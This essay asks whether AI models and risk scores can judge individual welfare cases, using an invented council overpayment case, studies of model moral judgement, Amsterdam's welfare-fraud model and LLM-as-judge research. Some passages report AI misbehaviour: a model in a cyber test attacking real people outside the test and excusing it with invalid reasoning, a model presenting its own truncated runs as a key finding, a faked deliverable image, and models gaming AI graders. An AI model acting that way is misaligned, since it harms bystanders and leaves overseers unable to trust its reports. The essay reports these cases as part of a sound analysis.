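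Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared people with leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o. The models had a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing. Most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" both to "Should the council waive Mrs Lowe's debt?" and to "Should the council recover it?", so the official who worded the question would unknowingly decide the case.

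Emotional but irrelevant details can also change models' moral judgements. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found shifts of more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The best comparison for people is research on disgust, such as experiments that seat participants in a dirty room. A 2015 review by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that disgust made moral judgements only slightly harsher, and perhaps no harsher after accounting for unpublished results. The two kinds of experiment use different scales and emotions, so their results can't be expressed as a ratio, but they don't support the idea that people are as easily swayed.

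Presentation also affects people's moral judgements. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas affected even professional philosophers' answers. A fair test of a model therefore compares how much irrelevant changes affect its verdicts with how much they affect people's, and with how much relevant changes affect the model's.

The second comparison is essential because a program that refused every request would be perfectly stable. Suppose the council's model refuses Mrs Lowe in 17 of 30 runs. Removing the evidence of hardship raises that to 26, and swapping the order of the two options raises it to 25. Her hardship therefore changes the refusal rate by 30 percentage points, only slightly more than the 27 points from the order of the options. Together, these results give an officer good reason not to rely on the model, although the first alone might reasonably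 suggest that it responds to hardship as an officer should.

### What counts as reasonable

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a shop's duty to clean up a spill within a "reasonable" time. Applying a standard takes judgement. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested whether models apply standards the way ordinary people do.

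The study put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each question asked for a number, such as how many weeks late a building project may reasonably finish. About half the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model was told not to reason first and answered every question 20 times.

The models' answers generally fell within the human range. They differed statistically from people's answers on 23 of the 25 questions, but the gap was very large on only four. Patel and colleagues were more concerned about the direction of the gap than its size, because the models seemed to favour governments and companies.

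| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution pollutes again | 50% | 30% |
| Months an employer can stop a former worker joining a rival | 6 | 12 |

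The models' lean is less consistent than the table suggests. On other questions, they tended to name a lower price than people did for a city's permit to demonstrate and to allow a technology company fewer data breaches, both of which are harder on the institution.

Some of the differences may also come from knowledge of the law. American immigration law sets a standard period of 90 days for removing someone after a final order, which is also the models' median. Most models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice before a landlord enters a flat, and several American states set that figure by statute. A model that recalls a statute gives a sensible answer to a question about what is "legally reasonable", but it uses a rule where the question called for a standard. Patel and colleagues report that models sometimes treat a standard as if it were fixed.

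A model could make a similar mistake by treating what is usual as reasonable. Earlier research by Kevin Tobia found that people place the reasonable amount somewhere between the average and the ideal. If carmakers typically spend little on extra safety, a model that gives the typical figure as the reasonable one will appear to favour them without having weighed anyone's interests. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of letters about recovering overpayments may learn that councils usually recover them, and treat that as the reasonable course for Mrs Lowe.

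The models also disagreed with one another less than people did on most questions. A council might welcome that consistency, because it is unfair for officers to treat similar cases differently. But if every council relied on models with the same slant, claimants would face that slant whichever officer or borough handled their case. The models' answers were somewhat closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and graduates, though Patel and colleagues describe these differences as modest.

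Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) says a study's results suggest that chatbots can mimic human reasoning surprisingly well. The study can't support that, because the models gave only numbers and the researchers never varied the facts of a case to see which ones changed the models' answers.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) varied the considerations by repeating three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts with models in place of people. In the negligence experiment, models' judgements, like ordinary people's, depended more on whether others in the same position usually take a precaution than on whether it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Textbooks teach the cost test. Under that test, leaving out a £50 handrail that would remove a 1% chance of a £10,000 injury is negligent, because the handrail costs less than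 the expected harm of £100.

This is better evidence of shared considerations than a match in the final numbers, because the same kind of fact changed both people's and models' verdicts, and it was not the kind a model would have learned from a textbook. The models may have learned it from the published experiments, so Haas's problem of imitation applies here too. Experiments run on people after a model's training data ends would show whether the agreement holds.

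### Words and conduct

Everything so far concerns what models write when asked a moral question. People often fall short of their stated principles. Models now take actions too, such as running programs and sending messages, so researchers can also compare what models do with what they say.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that models' moral language is a learned style. They gave 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. A judging model then sorted the replies into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Stages 1 and 2 concern punishment and self-interest, 3 and 4 concern social expectations and rules, and 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' replies,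 compared with roughly 20% for people. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, gave mostly stage 5 and 6 replies.

Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They also report that some models, such as gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices, which weakens this criticism. Heinz could steal the drug because he would be lonely without his wife or because life matters more than property, so the theft itself has no stage. Kasat and colleagues also concede that developers train models towards the kind of language Kohlberg ranked highest, so the high scores may show only that the scale and the training reward the same vocabulary. The models' choices were also text, so the study doesn't compare what models say with what they do.

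An incident in July 2026 does allow that comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions against real people who were not involved in the test, although no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

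AISI researchers later replayed the situation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They report that the model frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. In its working, the model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

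In these situations, the model said when asked that real people would come to harm. If it had mistaken them for simulated people, it should have said that nobody real would be harmed. This suggests that its stated reasoning was closer to an excuse for attacking than a cause. The model could evidently identify harm to a real person as the relevant consideration and apply it when asked, yet it frequently attacked during the task. This is close to a textbook case of moral performance without moral competence, at least in that setting, and even a good test made up of questions would have missed it.

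The setting was unusual because the model had a hacking task to complete and was working without its normal safeguards. A council's model has no such task, but it might have an instruction to meet a recovery target or to clear 40 files by the end of the day. Its answers to ethical questions would not show how it treats Mrs Lowe's file under that instruction, so the council would have to test it with the instruction in place.

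Developers can try to close the gap through training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of making older Claude models behave better. Training on examples that resembled a particular test improved results on that test but not in separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked better, and almost eliminated the model's own misconduct in a set of fictional scenarios. Training on documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and why, also helped.

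Those results fit the idea that a model can learn considerations that carry over to new situations, while examples of correct verdicts teach it only what to say in situations like the examples. That would be a reason for a council to train its model on officers' discussions of hard cases rather than on a list of past waivers and refusals. The council would still have to check the model's recommendations on new files, since a model could behave well in fictional scenarios without relying on those considerations.

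## Whether a statistical score can judge an individual case

The council's repayment program gives Mrs Lowe a 0.69 chance of repaying, with no written reasons that could be mistaken for thought. It bases that number on other people's debts, but the council has to decide what to do about Mrs Lowe's debt.

### What a score means for one person

Suppose a lender's program gives each of 100 people a 20% chance of defaulting. If the program is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people default, about 20 of them will default, though the number could easily be 15 or 25 by chance. Nobody can tell from the score which people will default, because all 100 have the same score.

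The 20% also depends on which facts the program uses. The table shows how that figure might change if somebody looked at two more facts about the same people.

| Comparison group | People | Defaults | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored at 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Those with rent arrears | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Those with rent arrears who lost a partner in the past year | 10 | 1 | 10% |

A recently widowed borrower with rent arrears belongs to all three groups, and each rate is correct for its group. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which rate to apply to her the reference class problem. Using more facts about her makes the group more like her but also smaller. In a group of ten with one default, a second default would double the rate, and a group that matched her in every respect would contain only her.

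Programs avoid tiny groups by combining the facts in a formula, but this makes the comparison less direct. *Precision justice* describes criminal-justice risk tools as comparing a person with aggregated records of people "like" them. To count as like Mrs Lowe, a person only needs weighted facts that add up to about the same total. A man who lives with his partner, no longer gets housing benefit, owes £400 and has £6,000 in savings also gets a total of 0.80 and a probability of 0.69, although no fact on his record matches hers.

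In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group rates to individuals. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport argued, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life will determine whether he does. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets this beside a reply by the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who argued that if every patient were unique in the way critics of statistics claim, doctors couldn't learn from their earlier patients either. Hill's point applies to the officer too, since an officer who thinks that widows usually pay in the end is also relying on a rate, but a rougher one drawn from fewer cases.

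### The case for formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the best-known case for formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He considered problems with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and concluded that a formula would never do worse than an expert who had the same recorded facts.

In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men seeking parole in Illinois, scored each 0 or 1, and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess then compared the sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. When the sum predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right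 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The sum also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Recht also reports two later reviews, in which experts rarely did better than formulas. Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons. Formulas did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and experts did clearly better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that formulas did better in 52% of 48 comparisons and experts in 10%.

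According to Recht, Meehl's rules almost guarantee this result. They require the same prediction for everyone with the same recorded facts, and they judge predictions by their average success. Suppose a group has a default rate of q and the forecaster gives everyone in it a probability of p. A common measure of error, the Brier score, squares the gap between each prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The average error is

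q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and it is lowest when p equals q. With a default rate of 20%, predicting 0.20 for everyone gives an error of 0.16, while predicting 0.10 gives 0.17. An expert with the same facts can at best match a formula that has the right rate.

That condition matters because the formula relies only on past rates. Recht warns that populations often change faster than organisations update their formulas, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working well. Meehl also left open-ended questions to experts, and an expert may still have to observe the patient and record the facts that go into the formula.

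### Bail and the missing outcomes

Machine learning made it possible to test the idea on a much larger scale. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail because a judge's decision to jail or release a defendant depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. In one simulation, their program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The reductions covered every category of crime, including violent crime, and the researchers reported that the program could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

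These gains are hard to verify because courts learn how defendants behave on release only when judges release them. If the program would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done. Released defendants with similar records are not a reliable basis for guessing, since the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the records.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using the courts' almost random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. Random assignment makes the two judges' defendants alike on average. The program can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and choose ten more to jail. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the program chose better than the strict judge. But this works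 only when the program jails more people than the lenient judge. Evaluating a policy that releases people whom judges jailed still requires estimating how they would have behaved, so the headline figures come from a simulation rather than a trial.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses loans to explain a newer approach by Ben-Michael and colleagues. A lender can make a mistake by approving somebody who defaults or by refusing somebody who would have repaid. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, loan officers refused 100 whom a program would have approved. On these cases, the program would have made 100 fewer mistakes than the officers if all 100 applicants would have repaid, and 100 more if all would have defaulted. The lender's records are compatible with either result.

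A randomised trial can answer the narrower question of whether officers make fewer mistakes when they see the score. In the invented trial below, each group of officers decides on 1,000 applicants.

| | Approved | Approved and defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without the score | 700 | 100 | 300 |
| Officers with the score | 700 | 70 | 300 |

Random assignment means both sets of applicants should contain about the same number of people who would default. The officers with the score approved 30 fewer of these people, so they must have refused 30 more of them, and therefore 30 fewer people who would have repaid. They made 60 fewer mistakes in all, although nobody observed whether the refused applicants would have repaid. As D'Amour explains, the same trial could give only a range for how well the program would do on its own.

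The council's records have a similar gap. The council knows whether people repaid only if it pursued their debts, so a program trained on those records had no repayment data for people whose debts the council waived. If officers usually waived the debts of the poorest claimants, 0.69 may be too high for someone as poor as Mrs Lowe.

### Broken legs

Meehl recognised that a person may know something decisive that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a table based on past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance close to zero. Adding broken legs to the formula would hardly help, because too many other rare events might keep a professor at home.

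Meehl's answer was to let experts make exceptions and count how often they were right. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 borrowers scored at 20% default. Suppose an officer interviews all 100, raises the probability to 90% for ten of them, and leaves the rest alone. If only two of the ten default, as the score implied, the average error rises from 0.16 to about 0.21. If eight default, it falls to 0.125. The officer improves on the score only if at least six of the ten default.

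This test is fair, and it guards against the common mistake of trusting weak evidence too much. A plaster cast is good evidence that someone will stay at home, but an officer may feel just as confident in an impression that a borrower was evasive. Making many exceptions based on such impressions will probably make the predictions worse, but an officer who makes none, perhaps out of deference to the program, will miss the cases where strong evidence justifies one.

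Mrs Lowe's headstone is partly a broken leg in Meehl's sense. If she is about to spend the £2,000 on it, she has less to repay with than her file suggests, and the council could later check whether officers were right to lower the scores of people in her position. But the headstone may also be a reason to let her keep the money even if she would repay in full. Meehl's test can't assess that reason, because payment records show only who paid.

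### Predicting the wrong thing

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that many scoring systems are illegitimate even by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Their critique covers any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and bases decisions about that person on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and assessed eight of the most consequential against seven objections.

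One objection is that developers have to predict something they can measure, which may differ from what matters. Optum's ImpactPro, which helps choose patients for extra care, predicts healthcare costs as a stand-in for needs. People with poor access to care may cost little however ill they are. COMPAS, an American program for estimating whether defendants will reoffend, predicts arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of one group can make its members look more dangerous. The council's program estimates the chance that a debtor will repay, which the council uses as a proxy for whether the debtor should have to.

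Even a good prediction may not show what to do. A college might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because of poor marks and the other because of a move to another city. Tutoring could help the first student but not the second. Decisions can also change the outcome, as when a lender charges a risky borrower more and so makes default more likely. Earlier decisions can distort the data too. Hospitals had been treating people with asthma in intensive care, so one medical program rated them as less likely to return to hospital.

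Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict individual lives accurately enough to justify such decisions. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant but predicted no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and about as well as a formula that used two facts. Epic claimed that its program for predicting sepsis scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but a later study found a score of 0.63. The remaining objections concern populations that differ from the training data, unequal error rates between groups, the difficulty of challenging a score, and people changing their behaviour to improve their scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify each system before anyone uses it, rather than critics having to prove harm.

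The objections about proxies and interventions are the most serious, because greater accuracy would not remove them. A program could predict arrests perfectly and still be unfair to people in heavily policed areas. The objection about accuracy is a weaker reason to prefer officials, because they have to predict the same outcomes and seldom did better in Meehl's comparisons. Wang and colleagues accept that a system's legitimacy depends partly on the alternatives, and they suggest simple formulas that people can inspect, fixed categories, and partial lotteries among those who qualify. Their evidence is uneven, and for Velogica, a life insurance program, it was only partial or circumstantial for all seven objections.

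Their conclusion is compatible with the bail results, because a program might predict reoffending better than judges do and still be a poor basis for deciding who goes to jail.

### What will happen, what she deserves and what to do

The council's decision involves three questions. The first is what will happen if it pursues the debt. The second is what Mrs Lowe deserves, which depends on why she kept quiet. The third is what the council should do, given those two answers, her hardship and fairness to other claimants. The score covers only part of the first question, because it estimates whether the council will recover the money but not how repayment would affect Mrs Lowe.

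It can't address the second, because the program would give the same 0.69 to a widow who shared Mrs Lowe's five recorded facts but had deliberately hidden her husband's death. Developers could add a measure of honesty, and the program would use it if honest and dishonest debtors repaid at different rates. But if dishonest people repaid less often, the measure would lower their scores and make the council more likely to drop their debts.

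The score doesn't settle the third question either, because somebody has to choose the threshold. On a simple calculation of gains and losses, the council's threshold of 0.60 is right if a failed attempt at recovery is 1.5 times as bad as a successful one is good, since 0.60 × 1 equals 0.40 × 1.5. No fitting procedure could derive that ratio from old payment records. Whoever chose the threshold made this value judgement without taking headstones into account, and perhaps without noticing that they were making it.

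Bail decisions depend largely on predicting what the defendant will do. Sentencing depends much less on prediction, because what the offender deserves is usually central. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that American courts nevertheless use predictions of reoffending for bail, sentencing and probation.

A council could instead train a program to predict whether its officers would grant a waiver. The program might reflect what people deserve and what is fair, because the officers weighed both. But it would still be predicting, this time about the officers, and Wang and colleagues warn that a program trained on biased decisions will be biased too. The council would still have to ask whether the officers had been right.

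### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair scoring system, and then compared it with its own staff. Caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a program called Smart Check to do the screening, so that it could run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them.

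Amsterdam's program gave each welfare application a risk score based on 15 facts and flagged those above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The facts included the applicant's assets and number of addresses but not gender, nationality or age, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the program, says that one employee checked whether a flag was justified and another investigated before a third made the decision.

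Developers trained the program on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned to predict which applications were "investigation-worthy". Staff had assigned that label, and the city admitted it was open to interpretation. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version.

| First version of the program | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
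| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The program appears biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows, but against Dutch applicants in the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. When groups differ in the share of their applications that need investigating, a program generally cannot equalise all these rates, and reducing one gap can widen another. The city chose to equalise the rates in the second row to share the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. Officials had to make this decision about fairness before anyone could say whether the program was biased.

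The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed most of the gap between nationalities. In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it in 2023. The table compares both versions with the caseworkers.

| | Caseworkers | First version | Adjusted version, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
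| More often wrongly flagged, by gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |
| Number flagged | About 7% | | More than caseworkers |
| Success at finding cases to investigate | | | About the same as caseworkers |

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for real applicants. More than half the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. For example, a program might catch 60% of the cases that need investigating and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. If half of 1,000 cases need investigating, it makes 300 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 75% of its flags are correct. If only 7% need investigating, it makes 42 correct flags and 186 wrong ones, so 18% are correct. The program is just as good at telling the two kinds of case apart, but most of the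 people it now flags have done nothing wrong. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the return of bias harder to explain.

The comparison with caseworkers is inexact because sources differ on whether they and the program screened the same applications. According to Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that the program fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the comparison is with their earlier work on other applications. Few other cases are available to show how such programs usually perform. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how public-sector systems behave once organisations are using them.

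The city ended the pilot in November 2023 and went back to caseworkers. The program had flagged more people without being any better at finding the right ones. That was a better reason to prefer the caseworkers than bias alone, because the adjusted program's mistakes fell more often on women and Dutch nationals, and the city's own analysis had found the same pattern in the caseworkers' mistakes.

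An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start. Its members argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it did not build a program to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a program might use many of the same records and methods, and its scores could be just as accurate. The city would still have to decide which group it should look for.

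## Whether an argument can be checked without knowing what produced it

A score contains no argument, so the only way to check it is to wait and see what people do, but an officer can check the argument in a letter of refusal before posting it. This suggests that people can assess a machine's argument without settling whether machines reason. If an argument is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion must be true, whether an officer, a language model or a series of coin tosses produced it. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what logicians call the genetic fallacy.

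On the pragmatic view, people should verify the results of language models and use them even if nobody knows how the models produce them. Melanie Mitchell has doubts about this view but gave Quanta Magazine a good example in its favour. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, relies on complex statistical associations that nobody has identified, and it seems to work.

The position is correct for any argument that somebody can check completely. Most of the letter to Mrs Lowe isn't like that.

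### How a program checks a proof

Complete checking is most nearly possible in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can verify. Here is a very small theorem about Mrs Lowe:

```
theorem write_off (Hardship MayWaive : Prop)
    (rule : Hardship → MayWaive)
    (fact : Hardship) : MayWaive :=
  rule fact
```

The first line introduces two statements, `Hardship` and `MayWaive`. The next two items are premises. `rule` is the premise that if she is in hardship, the council may waive the debt, and `fact` is the premise that she is in hardship. The conclusion, `MayWaive`, comes just before `:=`, and the last line is the proof. Lean treats `rule` as something that takes a proof of `Hardship` and returns a proof of `MayWaive`. It confirms that `fact` is a proof of `Hardship` and that the result matches the conclusion. If the theorem also had a premise `savings`, that she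 has savings, and the last line read `rule savings`, Lean would reject the proof because `rule` requires a proof that she is in hardship.

A difficult theorem may need many thousands of such steps, and a small core program checks them all in the same way. A model can find the steps by any method, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. If the writer fills a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, Lean warns that the proof is incomplete.

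Lean doesn't know what "hardship" means, and the proof would still pass if the term had any other name. In a 1976 paper described in Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program UNDERSTAND. He advised researchers to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Renaming the terms in a formal theorem also helps, because it forces the reader to look at the definitions.

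A definition can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so Lean evaluates 210 − 235 as 0. Suppose Mrs Lowe has £210 a week and the benefit rules allow for £235. Someone who used natural numbers to calculate what she has left over could prove, with every step valid, that she breaks even when she is actually £25 short.

People therefore have to confirm that the formal statement matches what its writer meant. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of its proof about a theory in particle physics, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Lean can verify the steps of such a proof, but a physicist has to judge whether the definitions describe the theory.

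### What a check leaves open

Computer code is harder to check completely, because a test shows only that a program gives the right output for a particular input. A program for calculating overpayments passes a test on Mrs Lowe's case if it prints £1,800, but a program that prints £1,800 for everyone would also pass. More tests would expose that mistake, but if they all used whole weeks, they could still miss an error in how the program treats a death on a Wednesday.

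A reader can confirm that the source cited for a factual claim exists and supports it, but this doesn't establish whether the source is accurate or what follows from it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran for the research group Epoch AI. Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked the 22% figure against the records would have found it correct.

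When a letter applies a legal rule, a checker can compare the wording with the regulation and, if the rule contains a number, do the calculation. The £11.25 hardship test can be checked this way, but no calculation determines whether a case is exceptional enough for a write-off, and two competent officers can read the same guidance correctly and disagree.

Moral weighing is the hardest part of an argument to check. A checker can confirm that the letter mentions the widow's hardship, that it doesn't count the savings twice, and that the council treated a similar case the same way last year, but still not know whether her hardship should outweigh her fault.

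### The refusal, line by line

Suppose a model has drafted this refusal, and the officer checks each sentence.

| Sentence in the draft | What the officer checks it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "We overpaid you £60 a week for 30 weeks, a total of £1,800, because you did not report your husband's death." | The file and a calculator | True |
| "This was claimant error, so the overpayment is recoverable." | The regulations and guidance | Correct |
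| "Your savings exceed the debt, so repaying it would not cause hardship." | The hardship test | True premise, invalid inference |
| "The council must therefore recover the money." | The guidance on discretion | Wrong |
| "We have considered all your circumstances." | The letter cannot settle this | Unknown |
| "They do not outweigh your duty to report changes and the need to protect public funds." | No external standard | Open |

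A reader who checked only the facts would accept the sentence about savings, since £2,000 is more than £1,800. The word "so" is the mistake, because the hardship test is about income, not savings, and Mrs Lowe meets it. The word "must" is also wrong, because the council can recover the money but doesn't have to.

"We have considered all your circumstances" is a claim about what led to the decision, so the officer can't verify it by examining the argument. Rerunning the model with facts removed would give some evidence about what affected its recommendation. The officer could also make the sentence true by considering the recipient's circumstances before signing.

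The draft leaves out the bereavement's effect on Mrs Lowe, the possibility that a registrar misled her, and the £25 shortfall. The officer can find such gaps by going through her request, the file and the factors listed in the guidance, and checking which of them the letter addresses. This check can never show that nothing is missing. The headstone, for example, isn't in the file, and one more fact like that can defeat a good case for refusing her, even though adding a premise to a valid proof never makes it invalid.

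The officer then corrects the letter. The new version accepts that Mrs Lowe is in hardship, deals with the registrar and the headstone, and refuses the waiver because other widows reported a death promptly and lost the £60 at once. It passes every check in the table that has an external standard, but a letter granting the waiver could pass them too. The checks have protected Mrs Lowe from a refusal based on a misunderstanding of the hardship test, but the officer cannot use them to choose between the two corrected letters.

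### Rubrics and models as judges

This kind of checking is slow, so organisations look for substitutes. One is a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, like the philosophers' lists in MoReBench. A rubric can break a vague question about quality into smaller ones, but the total score can mislead. Hong and colleagues scored six models on Epoch's own work, using the criteria it applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their outputs if an employee had submitted it. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a wider gap on another set of office tasks, where the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of tasks.

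Arithmetic explains some of this gap. If a letter has to get ten points right and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 35% of its letters will get all ten right. A letter that gets nine right can also still be a poor one if the missing point is hardship.

Developers increasingly use another language model to apply the rubric. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared how five models and six clinicians rated answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Each answer was rated from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The researchers counted a model as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, reaching equivalence on four criteria. GPT-5 rated more harshly than the clinicians on eight criteria, and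 Gemini 2.5 Pro rated more leniently on eight. A weighted combination of models reached equivalence on five.

The models agreed with one another more than the clinicians did. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, pairs of models averaged 0.51, pairs of clinicians 0.37, and a model paired with a clinician 0.24. A council that used three models as judges might therefore take their agreement as confirmation when they share the same mistake. None of the models found any demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, although clinicians found some. The models also tended to give longer answers higher scores. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.20 for clinicians, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini.

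The clinicians were themselves biased towards answers written by other clinicians, and their disagreements make them an imperfect standard. Their ratings also cost $9.17 per answer, compared with about $0.12 for the most expensive model. Williams and colleagues used simple prompts and models from 2025, so better results may be possible. They note that an earlier OpenAI study found a model equivalent to experts on all 34 criteria. In that study, clinicians had written specific requirements for each case, such as stating a dose, and the model only had to check whether an answer met them. The comparison suggests that a council could reasonably use a model to check whether a letter applies the £11.25 test, but should be much more cautious about using one to judge whether the letter is fair.

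### When the writer aims at the check

A model that learns to pass the proof checker Lean will produce valid proofs, because Lean accepts only valid ones, but if the checker is another model, it may just learn to write longer text. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

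This changes how likely a passing letter is to be good. Suppose half of all draft letters are good, and a judging model passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A letter that passes then has an 83% chance of being good. If the drafting model learns to write letters that the judging model passes, and 80% of its bad letters get through, the chance falls to 54%. The officer might see the same letter and the same result in both cases. So when a check is imperfect, knowing what produced an argument matters, because the source affects how likely a bad argument is to pass.

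The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a freelance design project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* points out that a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to detect the fakery. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

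### Judging research

Research proposals are a useful test of judgement because nobody can look up which one is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. They asked models which proposal the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

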